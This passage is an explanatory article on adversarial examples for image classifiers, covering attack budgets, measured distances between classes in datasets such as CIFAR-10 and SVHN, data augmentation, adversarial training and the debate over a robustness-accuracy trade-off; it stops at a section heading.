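# The distance between image classes under adversarial perturbation, and how data augmentation changes it

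## What are attack budgets, class distances and data augmentation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on many thousands of labelled pictures. Someone who makes a change to a picture too small for a person to notice can often make the network return a wrong label, even if it labelled the original correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect networks' vulnerability to such changes, gives the example of a stop sign that a system may take for a speed-limit sign after it is altered.

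The distance between image classes limits how robust any classifier can be. Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are so alike that small changes can turn both into the same third picture. A classifier has to give that third picture one label, so it will be wrong about one of the two. People seldom train on the original pictures alone. They usually apply data augmentation, which means cropping, mirroring and recolouring the pictures at random, and this can change the distance between classes. For example, a crop can bring pictures that were far apart closer together.

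### Pictures as points

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three values for red, green and blue. The values run from 0 to 255, and dividing them by 255 scales them to between 0 and 1. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each picture therefore consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. These numbers define a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the difference between two pictures can be measured as the distance between their points.

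Two ways of measuring that distance matter here. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference between the two lists of numbers. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences:

$$\|x-z\|_\infty=\max_i |x_i-z_i|,\qquad \|x-z\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-z_i)^2}$$

For example, the two-pixel grey images (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.6) differ by 0.3 at each pixel, so their ℓ∞ distance is 0.3 and their ℓ2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.09), about 0.42.

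The two measures roughly agree for two pixels but can differ widely for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. Changing every number by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, while changing a single number by 0.5 gives 0.5 for both. A limit on ℓ∞ therefore permits a faint change everywhere, while a limit on ℓ2 permits a strong change in a few places. A distance is hard to interpret unless its norm (the rule for measuring it) is also given.

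### The attack budget

The attack budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses both. All the images within the budget of a given image form its perturbation set. In ℓ∞ this set is a small box around the image, cut off wherever a pixel value would drop below 0 or rise above 1.

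Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example in these terms. A classifier g computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Let x be an image that g correctly assigns to class c. An image z is adversarial for g at x if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z)\neq c,\qquad d(x,z)\le \varepsilon,\qquad z\in[0,1]^d$$

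The first condition is that the label changed, the second is that z is within the budget, and the third is that z is still a valid image.

Setting ε to 8/255 is a convention. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted a set of changes that leaves an image looking the same to a person. They used the ℓ∞ box as a reasonable approximation and left better notions of visual similarity to later research. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), attacks at 8/255 alter CIFAR-10 images so strongly that even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of them, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. This objection concerns how well the benchmark represents real attackers. It doesn't affect the geometry, since one can ask whether two perturbation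 sets overlap at any ε.

Four datasets recur in the measurements. The counts and budgets below come from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). The budget of 0.031 is 8/255, rounded.

| Dataset | What the images show | Training / test images | Classes | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, in grey | 60,000 / 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
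| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | 73,257 / 26,032 | 10 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 50,000 / 10,000 | 10 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Photographs of animals, from a subset of the large ImageNet collection | 257,748 / 10,150 | 9 | 0.005 |

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter. An image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly everywhere in its perturbation set. Yang and colleagues call this quantity astuteness and write it as a probability over images x with true labels y, where B(x, ε) is the perturbation set:

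$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,g(x')=y\ \text{ for all } x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)\,\big]$$

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model makes no mistake anywhere in the image's perturbation set. A set in 3,072 dimensions holds far too many images to check one by one, so in practice a tester runs an attack, an algorithm that searches the set for a mistake. The image fails if the attack finds one, but the attack may miss mistakes, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier counts only images for which it can prove that no mistake exists, which gives a lower bound called certified accuracy. Accuracy under attack can therefore never fall below certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes.

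How far measured robust accuracy exceeds the true value depends on the attack. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. When they ran it on more than 50 published classifiers, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Older robustness figures are therefore somewhat suspect.

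The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make a loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's scores favour the wrong label. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that procedure:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For an image x with label y, the inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ in the allowed set S with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data distribution 𝒟. If the loss were small for every allowed change to every image, no attack within the budget could succeed.

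Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The algorithm starts somewhere in the perturbation set, works out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves every value a small step in that direction. It moves any result that falls outside the set back to the nearest point inside, then repeats the process from there. The network then trains on the resulting image with the original label. To check whether PGD misses points with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at very similar losses, which is good evidence, though not proof, that PGD finds about the worst points that gradient-based methods can find. They grant that isolated worse points may exist.

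Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack, but a large gap remains between accuracy on attacked and unaltered images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2017 reached 46 per cent accuracy against the strongest attacks it was tested on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected models published up to 2024 from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255.

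### Distance to another class and distance to the boundary

Two different quantities go by the name of "distance" in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The distance between an image and the nearest image with a different label depends on the dataset and the norm, not on any network. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) calls the smallest such distance in a dataset the classwise distance.

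A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one or more per label, and the decision boundary is where those regions meet. The boundary distance of an image is the smallest change to it that alters the model's prediction. Retraining the model may change every boundary distance, but it doesn't change the classwise distance, which doesn't depend on the model.

The two-pixel images are 0.3 apart in ℓ∞. Suppose one is a cat, the other is a dog, and a classifier labels both correctly. The label must switch somewhere on the straight line between them, and that point is within 0.15 of at least one image, so at least one image has a boundary distance of 0.15 or less. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can reach the midpoint, (0.35, 0.75), from either image, so no classifier is robust on both. The factor of two arises because two perturbation sets do not overlap only if the images are more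 than 2ε apart, which on CIFAR-10 means more than 16/255, or about 0.063.

The data therefore set an upper limit on boundary distances but no lower limit, so a badly placed boundary can pass 0.01 away from the cat. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 93.81 per cent on clean images and 0.00 per cent under a ten-step PGD attack at 0.031. Every test image that it labelled correctly had a boundary within 0.031, although the nearest training image of another class was never closer than 0.220.

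The classwise distance also depends on a single pair of images, because it is the smallest distance between any two with different labels. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, split evenly over ten classes, form more than a billion such pairs. One duplicate picture with two labels can reduce the distance to zero even when practically all other images are far from every other class. A classifier would then fall only slightly short of perfect robust accuracy. If a tenth of the images overlapped with another class, the loss could be serious, but the classwise distance would still be zero. The share of images that overlap therefore has to be measured separately. Xiong and colleagues found no standard way to measure separation on concrete datasets.

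### The standard augmentations

Data augmentation adds variety to the training images by generating a new random version of an image each time it is used in training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that random crops put objects at different positions and scales, which makes a model less sensitive to an object's position. Most augmentation recipes are built from five transformations.

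**Horizontal flip.** With probability one half, mirror the image left to right.

**Pad-and-crop** adds a border of 4 black pixels to each side of a 32 × 32 image, then cuts out a 32 × 32 window at a random position. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) describes this as the classical random crop for CIFAR-10. The crop shifts the picture by at most 4 pixels in each direction, so it keeps at least 28 × 28 of the original pixels, about 77 per cent.

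A **random resized crop** cuts a rectangle of random size, shape and position from an image and stretches it to the full size of the image. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) allows the rectangle to cover anything from 8 to 100 per cent of the area. In the strongest setting of Luo and colleagues, the lower limit is 10 per cent, which leaves a patch of roughly 10 × 10 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image. The program then enlarges this patch to 32 × 32.

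**Colour jitter** changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by random amounts. In the same strongest setting, it is applied with probability 0.8, scaling each of the first three by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 and shifting the hue by up to a tenth of the colour wheel.

**Grayscale.** With a small probability, 0.2 in that setting, remove the colour and keep only the brightness.

Supervised adversarial training, which uses labels, normally uses only the flip and pad-and-crop. The harsher mixture comes from contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by matching two altered copies of the same image. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the SimCLR method, reports that combining random crops with colour distortion was crucial to good performance. A recipe's augmentation strength is how far it may alter an image.

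Every augmentation recipe assumes that an altered image keeps its label. When the program mirrors a photograph of a frog, it keeps the label "frog", and nobody checks the result. The label is plainly right for a mirrored frog but doubtful for a mirrored 7. Yang and colleagues describe augmentation for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet but none for the two datasets of digits. Cropping can also make a label wrong, since a 10 × 10 patch from the corner of a frog photograph may contain no frog. Contrastive learning uses no labels but similarly assumes that two crops of one picture show the same thing.

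The attack budget does not limit augmentation. Shifting an image by one pixel changes some pixel values along a sharp edge between black and white by nearly 1, about thirty times the usual ℓ∞ budget. In adversarial training, the program first augments the image, and the attack then searches the perturbation set around the augmented copy. A wide gap between the original images therefore does not guarantee that a classifier can still tell the classes apart after augmentation and attack.

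## How far apart are images of different classes?

In the standard unaugmented image datasets, images of different classes are more than twice the usual attack budget apart once a handful of faulty images are removed. The main evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who measured distances in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Earlier researchers had argued that a robust classifier must give up some accuracy. That would make sense if classes overlapped or were very close together, so Yang and colleagues checked whether they were.

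### Finding the nearest image of another class

A dataset is r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. Nobody can check this for every picture that might ever exist, so Yang and colleagues checked it for the pictures in the datasets. For each training image, they computed the ℓ∞ distance to every training image with a different label and kept the smallest:

$$s(x_i)=\min_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\|x_i-x_j\|_\infty$$

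Each CIFAR-10 image can be compared with 45,000 training images of other classes. The train-train separation is the smallest s over the whole training set, which is the classwise distance of that set. The test-train separation is the smallest s between any test image and a training image of another class. The search was exact. Faster programs often return a near neighbour that may not be the nearest, which could only have overestimated the minimum.

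The train-train separation on CIFAR-10 is 0.212, or 54 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. This means that in the closest pair of training images with different labels, the largest difference in any colour value is 54 steps.

Yang and colleagues do not report distances between test images. A close pair with different labels would matter because researchers compute robust accuracy on the test set. Such a pair is unlikely in CIFAR-10, though, because the test set has only 45 million pairs with different labels, compared with about 1.1 billion in the training set.

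### When two perturbation sets meet

How large a distance is large enough? For the two-pixel cat and dog the answer was more than 2ε, and the same holds for any two images x and z. If some picture w belongs to both perturbation sets, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x,z)\le d(x,w)+d(w,z)\le \varepsilon+\varepsilon=2\varepsilon$$

so images more than 2ε apart cannot share a reachable picture. If they are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint, (x + z)/2, is within ε of both. It is also a valid image, because each of its values is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. Cutting the perturbation sets off at 0 and 1 therefore never keeps apart two sets that would otherwise meet.

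Rounding to whole colour steps doesn't help the defender either, at least in ℓ∞. If two values differ by 15 steps, their midpoint rounds to a value 7 steps from one and 8 from the other, both within a budget of 8/255.

A dataset therefore stops being adversarially separable when the budget reaches half its classwise distance. The table gives this critical radius for each dataset, calculated from the train-train separation.

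| Dataset | Train-train separation | Test-train separation | Critical radius | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Critical radius ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 (94/255) | 0.1 or 0.3 | 3.7 or 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) | 8/255 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) | 8/255 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) | 0.005 | 18 |

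In all four datasets, images of different classes are far enough apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap, as Yang and colleagues say. They summarise the separation as 3 to 7 times the typical budget ε, a range that leaves out Restricted ImageNet, where the distance is 36 times the budget. But two perturbation sets already touch when the images are 2ε apart, so the relevant margin is half as large as these ratios. SVHN has the smallest margin, since raising its budget from 8/255 to 12/255 would be enough for two perturbation sets to touch.

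The choice of budget matters as much as the distance. Yang and colleagues use 0.1 for MNIST, but the Towards Data Science blog post *Adversarial Examples* gives 0.3 as the most common value. MNIST is still separable at 0.3, but only just. The budget of 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet is also small by current standards. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests defences on ImageNet at 4/255, or about 0.016. At that budget, the margin for Restricted ImageNet would fall from 18 to a little under 6, which is still comfortable.

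The critical radii for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet are large in visual terms. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, includes SSIM measurements of attacked images. SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The average SSIM between an attacked image and its original was 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. These are not CIFAR-10 images, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an attacker would have to damage a CIFAR-10 image quite visibly before the closest two classes met.

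### Faulty images and random labels

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) assumes that classes are separated by a nonzero minimum distance, and counts a change as an adversarial attack only if it is smaller than half that distance. Without clean-up, the minimum would be zero for two of the four datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, so the assumption does not quite hold for the raw data.

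In SVHN, one picture appears twice in the training set, once labeled "one" and once labeled "five". Two other pictures, which are very similar, also carry those labels, and the "one" label is plainly wrong. After Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images, the minimum distance rose to 0.094. Restricted ImageNet has three pictures that each appear twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog, plus two other training images that Yang and colleagues describe as highly noisy.

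Removing duplicates is easy to defend, since no classifier can label both copies correctly, even without an attack. Removing mislabelled images requires human judgement, and searching for them among the closest pairs will push the minimum distance up. The removed images make up only about 0.004 per cent of SVHN and 0.003 per cent of Restricted ImageNet, so removing them barely changes the share of images that are well separated, but it determines the minimum.

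Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement after giving every image a random label. If images of the same class tend to resemble each other, random labels should bring the classes closer together, because two similar cat pictures will usually have different labels. The table shows the smallest and the average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour with a different label.

| Dataset | Minimum, real labels | Minimum, random labels | Mean, real labels | Mean, random labels |
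|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

The minimum distance between classes drops in every case when the labels are random, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the real classes are much better separated than random groups of images. That is right for the minima, but randomly labelled CIFAR-10 also passes the separability test at a budget of 8/255. The test requires a distance above 0.063, and the randomly labelled version has a minimum of 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images. Some classifier could therefore be robust on all of these training images without having learned anything that carries over to new ones. Passing the test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 thus reflects how far apart any two photographs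 lie in 3,072 dimensions at least as much as it reflects the difference between cats and dogs.

MNIST behaves differently at its larger perturbation budget of 0.3, where images of different classes must be more than 0.6 apart. This holds for the real labels but not for the random ones, so the separation at this budget depends partly on how the images are labeled.

### Distances in ℓ2

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, ran the same kind of exact search in the ℓ2 norm. The closest differently labelled training images are 2.751 apart on CIFAR-10, 2.398 on MNIST, 1.599 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 1.577 on SVHN, from which they first removed two mislabelled pictures. With the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, images on CIFAR-10 must be more than 1.0 apart. The closest pair is about 2.8 times that far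 apart, compared with 3.4 times the required distance in ℓ∞.

Towards Data Science mentions 4.5 as a high ℓ2 budget for MNIST. The two closest images of different digits are only 2.398 apart, so an attacker with that budget could turn one into the other. The same dataset can therefore be separable at a common ℓ∞ budget and far from separable at an ℓ2 budget that researchers have also used.

Could one have worked out the ℓ2 result from the ℓ∞ result, or the other way round? For the difference v between two images with d colour values,

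$$\|v\|_\infty\le\|v\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|v\|_\infty$$

The distance between classes needs to be measured separately in each norm, because neither measurement here guarantees enough distance in the other norm. An ℓ2 distance of 2.751 guarantees an ℓ∞ distance of only 2.751/√3072, or about 0.050, which is less than the required 0.063. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees an ℓ2 distance of only 0.212, which is less than the required 1.0.

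ℓ2 distances also depend on the size of the picture. Kienitz and colleagues resized CIFAR-10 to several resolutions, and the minimum rose from 2.157 at 26 × 26 pixels to 2.843 at 34 × 34. Dividing each minimum by the square root of the number of colour values gives between 0.048 and 0.050 every time. Almost all of the increase therefore comes from having more numbers to add up, and a fixed ℓ2 budget is a weaker threat to separation on larger pictures.

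The ℓ2 figures are less settled than the ℓ∞ ones. Kienitz and colleagues give half the SVHN distance as 0.788 in one table and 1.003 in another, without explaining the difference. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, find the same 2.398 for MNIST as Kienitz and colleagues, but a different figure for CIFAR-10, 2.830. Two exact searches over the same images should agree, so the two groups probably prepared the images slightly differently. Both CIFAR-10 figures are well above 1.0. Kienitz and colleagues also have a more basic objection to using half the nearest-neighbour distance as the limit, because a blend of many images from another class can lie closer than any single one of them.

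### The minimum and the rest of the distribution

Since a single pair can set the minimum, a fuller summary is the share of images whose nearest differently labelled neighbour is within a distance t:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\,i:\ s(x_i)\le t\,\}\big|$$

The minimum distance is the point where F first rises above zero. An image has a conflict at budget ε if its perturbation set overlaps that of an image from another class, and F(2ε) is the share of images with at least one conflict. When SVHN's faulty images are left in, the minimum distance is 0, but F(2ε) can hardly be more than a few thousandths of a per cent.

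Yang and colleagues plot the distances as histograms, and the averages in the table above show roughly how far most of the data lies from the minimum. On average, a CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from its nearest neighbour of another class, more than twice the minimum and nearly eight times the 0.063 required for a perturbation of 8/255. SVHN has the narrowest margin of the datasets, but its average is still 0.264, about four times the requirement, so most of its images are far from conflicting with an image of another class.

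The minimum distance also depends on the number of images. Adding images creates new pairs and removes none, so the minimum can only stay the same or fall, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of images. As expected, the test-train separation is larger than the train-train separation on all four datasets. For CIFAR-10, the test-train search covers 450 million differently labelled pairs, fewer than half as many as the search within the training set. The figure of 0.212 therefore applies only to one set of 50,000 images. With a billion photographs of the same animals and vehicles, the minimum could be much smaller.

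Yang and colleagues accept that classes may come close together in the limit of infinitely many samples, but reply that close pairs are too rare to turn up in the test sets. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a training image of another class within a distance of 0.063. If 0.03 per cent of all such pictures had one, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that a random sample of 10,000 contained none of them, because 0.9997 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.05. The true share is therefore probably below 0.03 per cent, provided that the test set is a fair sample of the pictures a classifier will be given. This estimate covers only conflicts with the 50,000 training images, and the minimum distance over all possible pictures could still be zero. The share is still more useful than that minimum for judging the accuracy of a classifier tested on CIFAR-10.

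### Why pixel distance is a poor guide to likeness

Because ℓ∞ counts only the largest difference, it can rate two nearly identical pictures as far apart. Suppose someone copies a photograph of a dog, turns one black pixel white and labels the copy "cat". The ℓ∞ distance between the two pictures is 1, the largest possible. Their ℓ2 distance is √3, about 1.73, which is less than the ℓ2 distance between any two differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10.

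The ℓ∞ answer is correct as far as robustness goes. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can't remove a white pixel, so a classifier could safely tell the two pictures apart by that pixel, though it would be a poor way to tell cats from dogs.

Almost every pair of different MNIST digits is at or near an ℓ∞ distance of 1, because at least one pixel is ink in one image and background in the other. A Towards Data Science post computed average distances within and between digits, using 100 random images of each. In ℓ∞ every average was 1, even between images of the same digit. In ℓ2 the 2s were closer on average to the 1s than to other 2s, and the 8s were also closer to the 1s than to other 8s. The post attributes this to differences in handwriting, which can alter more pixels than a change of digit. That seems right for a digit as compact as a 1.

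Park and colleagues tested this more directly with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of the closest training image.

| Dataset | Accuracy with ℓ∞ distance | Accuracy with ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.92% | 96.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.23% | 35.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.53% | 17.56% |

Another table in the same paper lists the ℓ∞ error rates, such as 81.77 per cent for CIFAR-10, as accuracies. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would have an error rate of 90 per cent. For about four test images in five, the closest training image in ℓ∞ belongs to a different class. This also explains the odd result that random labels hardly changed the average distance on CIFAR-10. If an image's nearest neighbour usually has a different label already, shuffling the labels won't change the distance much.

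Park and colleagues point out that the largest distances within a class far exceed the smallest distances between classes, so a test image may well be closer to the wrong class than to its own. From this they draw a stronger conclusion, contrary to Yang and colleagues, that a conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent in pixel space. I don't think that follows, because the result concerns one rule for labelling images, and a different rule may do well on the same data.

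A classifier that gives each test image the label of the nearest training image scores poorly on CIFAR-10, while ordinary neural networks label more than 90 per cent of the same test images correctly. This suggests that wide separation between classes in pixel space is a poor guide to how easily a classifier can learn them from examples.

### Larger and generated datasets

Park and colleagues repeated and extended the ℓ∞ measurement. They found minimum distances of 0.737 for MNIST and 0.211 for CIFAR-10, practically the same as Yang and colleagues' values, and 0.235 for Restricted ImageNet, where the earlier value was 0.180. For STL-10, a set of larger photographs with 27,648 colour values each, the minimum was 0.369.

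CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 finer classes. Park and colleagues report a minimum ℓ∞ distance of 0.067, or 17 colour steps, for this dataset. That would put the critical radius at 8.5/255, barely above the budget of 8/255 that researchers normally use on it. But they also report a minimum of 0 in ℓ2 and in the norm that counts how many values differ. These figures can't all be true of the same images, because two images at distance 0 in any of these norms are identical, so their ℓ∞ distance must also be 0.

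The zero is probably right for the dataset as published. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on cheaper image classification whose method relies on well-separated classes, reports a search for identical images with different labels, which found 3 in 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, 4 in 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet, 8 in 40,000 from ImageNet-1K and none in CIFAR-10. *OCCAM* treats these counts as a sign that the datasets are clean, and they are a very small share of the data. But even one such duplicate makes a dataset's classwise distance zero.

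Searching a sample also misses most duplicates, because both copies have to be in it. If the 20,000 CIFAR-100 images were drawn at random from the 50,000 in the training set, the chance that both copies of a given pair were included was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Three pairs in the sample would then suggest about 19 in the whole training set.

No comparable nearest-neighbour distances seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026 for the full ImageNet collection or for computer-generated training images. The lack of distances for generated images matters more, because these images now make up much of the data in some of the strongest robust training recipes. For their best results, Park and colleagues added one million images generated by a diffusion model, which made up 70 per cent of each training batch, but they give pixel distances only for the original datasets. Increasing the collection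 from 50,000 images to 1.05 million multiplies the number of pairs by about 440, and a single mislabelled generated image could set the minimum distance for the entire collection.

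## If the classes are separated, why are trained models not fully robust?

If the classes are separated, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier always exists, but no training method has come close to finding one for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists by constructing one, and their construction relies on information about the classes that no training set contains.

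### A robust classifier for any separated classes

Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Let X⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all images of class i, and let the distance from a picture to a class be its distance to the nearest image in that set. The classifier gives a picture x one score per class, which is this distance divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score:

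$$f(x)_i=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,X^{(i)}\big),\qquad g(x)=\arg\min_i f(x)_i$$

An image x of class y has a score of 0 for y, because it belongs to that class. Its score for any other class is at least 2, because every image of another class is at least 2r away.

Now an attacker replaces x with a picture x′ at most r away. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x′ to a class is at most the distance from x′ to x plus the distance from x to the class. The same holds with x and x′ swapped, so the distance to any class changes by at most r, and every score changes by at most 1:

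$$|f(x)_i-f(x')_i|\le\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,x')}{r}\le 1$$

The score for the true class therefore rises from 0 to at most 1, and every other score is still at least 2 − 1 = 1, so no other class can score lower than the true one.

For example, suppose each picture is a single number, with the only cat at 0.2 and the only dog at 0.8. They are 0.6 apart, so r is 0.3. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can move the cat to 0.45, where its cat score is 0.25/0.3, about 0.83, and its dog score is 0.35/0.3, about 1.17. The classifier still outputs "cat". With a budget of exactly 0.3, the attacker can move either animal to 0.5, where both scores are 1, so however the classifier breaks the tie, it will misclassify one of them. Yang and colleagues state the theorem for attacks up to and including r, but it holds only for attacks smaller than r, or for classes more than 2r apart.

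The tie doesn't matter for CIFAR-10 at the usual attack budget of 8/255. The critical radius is 0.106, so an attack of that size on a training image can raise the true class's score to at most 0.30 and can't lower any other class's score below 1.70.

### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof computes its scores from the support of each class, meaning every image the class could ever produce. In practice, we have only samples. Replacing the supports with the training images gives the nearest-neighbour classifier. At 8/255, this classifier is perfectly robust on the CIFAR-10 training images, but in tests by Park and colleagues using ℓ∞ distance, it mislabelled about four in five test images even without an attack.

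Yang and colleagues point out that the two classifiers coincide only when the supports are known or the sample is infinite. They also accept that distances between finite samples don't prove that perfect robustness on new images is possible. That conclusion also requires the samples to represent the supports well. To show that neural networks, and not only distance formulas, can represent robust classifiers, they built proof-of-concept networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets. This leaves open how to train such a network without already knowing the answers.

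### The argument for an inevitable trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues had argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that training may not be at fault. They constructed a data distribution on which any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have low robust accuracy. As Yang and colleagues describe it, each example has a label, either +1 or −1, and a list of features. The first feature usually equals the label but has a small probability of having the wrong sign. Each of the other features comes from a bell curve centred on m for one label and −m for the other, so it carries only a little information.

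Suppose the first feature is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and there are 1,000 weak features with m = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95 per cent accurate. One that averages the weak features is about 99.9 per cent accurate, because averaging reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 while the centre stays at 0.1. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can move the centre of the weak features from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the averaging classifier wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. The first classifier is still 95 per cent accurate under this attack, because a change of 0.2 can't turn 1 into −1.

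Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not r-separated. A bell curve never reaches zero, and the first feature is sometimes wrong, so the same point can come from either class. Apart from a few faulty images, the standard image datasets don't have this overlap at the usual perturbation budgets, which counters the claim that a trade-off is unavoidable on them. Yang and colleagues also cite other researchers' calculations that the lowest possible robust error on standard datasets is zero at typical budgets.

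Another part of Yang and colleagues' reply is weaker because it compares two different quantities. The bound applies only if the perturbation budget is at least 2m, and they argue that real budgets are much smaller than the measured separation. But m describes the average of a single feature, while the measured separation is the distance between the closest pair of images from different classes. Two classes of photographs can be well separated even if every pixel has almost the same average in both. A network trained only for accuracy might still rely on thousands of faint differences that an attacker can reverse, even though a more robust rule exists.

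### How large the gap is

In April 2026, the best robust accuracy RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71 per cent. The model that achieved it dates from 2024 and correctly labels 93.68 per cent of unaltered test images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026. Bunzel reports 75.28 per cent for the most robust model, but this is the accuracy under AutoAttack of MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network. An attack adapted to the modification lowers its accuracy to 73.10 per cent.

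Out of 10,000 test images, the leading model gets 632 wrong without any attack, and attacks make it fail on another 1,997. About three quarters of its shortfall from 100 per cent accuracy under attack therefore comes from images it labels correctly without an attack. A target of 100 per cent assumes that every attacked image still shows its original class. Progress has been considerable but slow. On the same leaderboard, the network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04 per cent, the best entry from 2020 scores 65.87 per cent, and the best from 2023 scores 71.07 per cent.

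Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary models on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared 98 robust models with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.50 per cent accuracy, and found that they were 12.0 percentage points less accurate on average. Part of this gap arises because some of the robust models use older or weaker network designs. The average gap was 7.6 points when they were compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

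If the distance between classes limited robustness, models should be more robust on datasets whose classes are farther apart. The table compares the distance between classes in each dataset with the results Yang and colleagues obtained from adversarial training, tested with a ten-step PGD attack.

| Dataset | Critical radius ÷ budget | Test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 18 | 82.25% |
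| MNIST | 3.7 | 98.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 43.51% |
| SVHN | 1.5 | 54.17% |

CIFAR-10 has more than twice as much room between classes as SVHN, but models trained on it are less accurate under attack. MNIST has about as much room as CIFAR-10, yet its models are far more accurate under attack. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but something other than the minimum distance must explain most of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

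### Scores that change too fast

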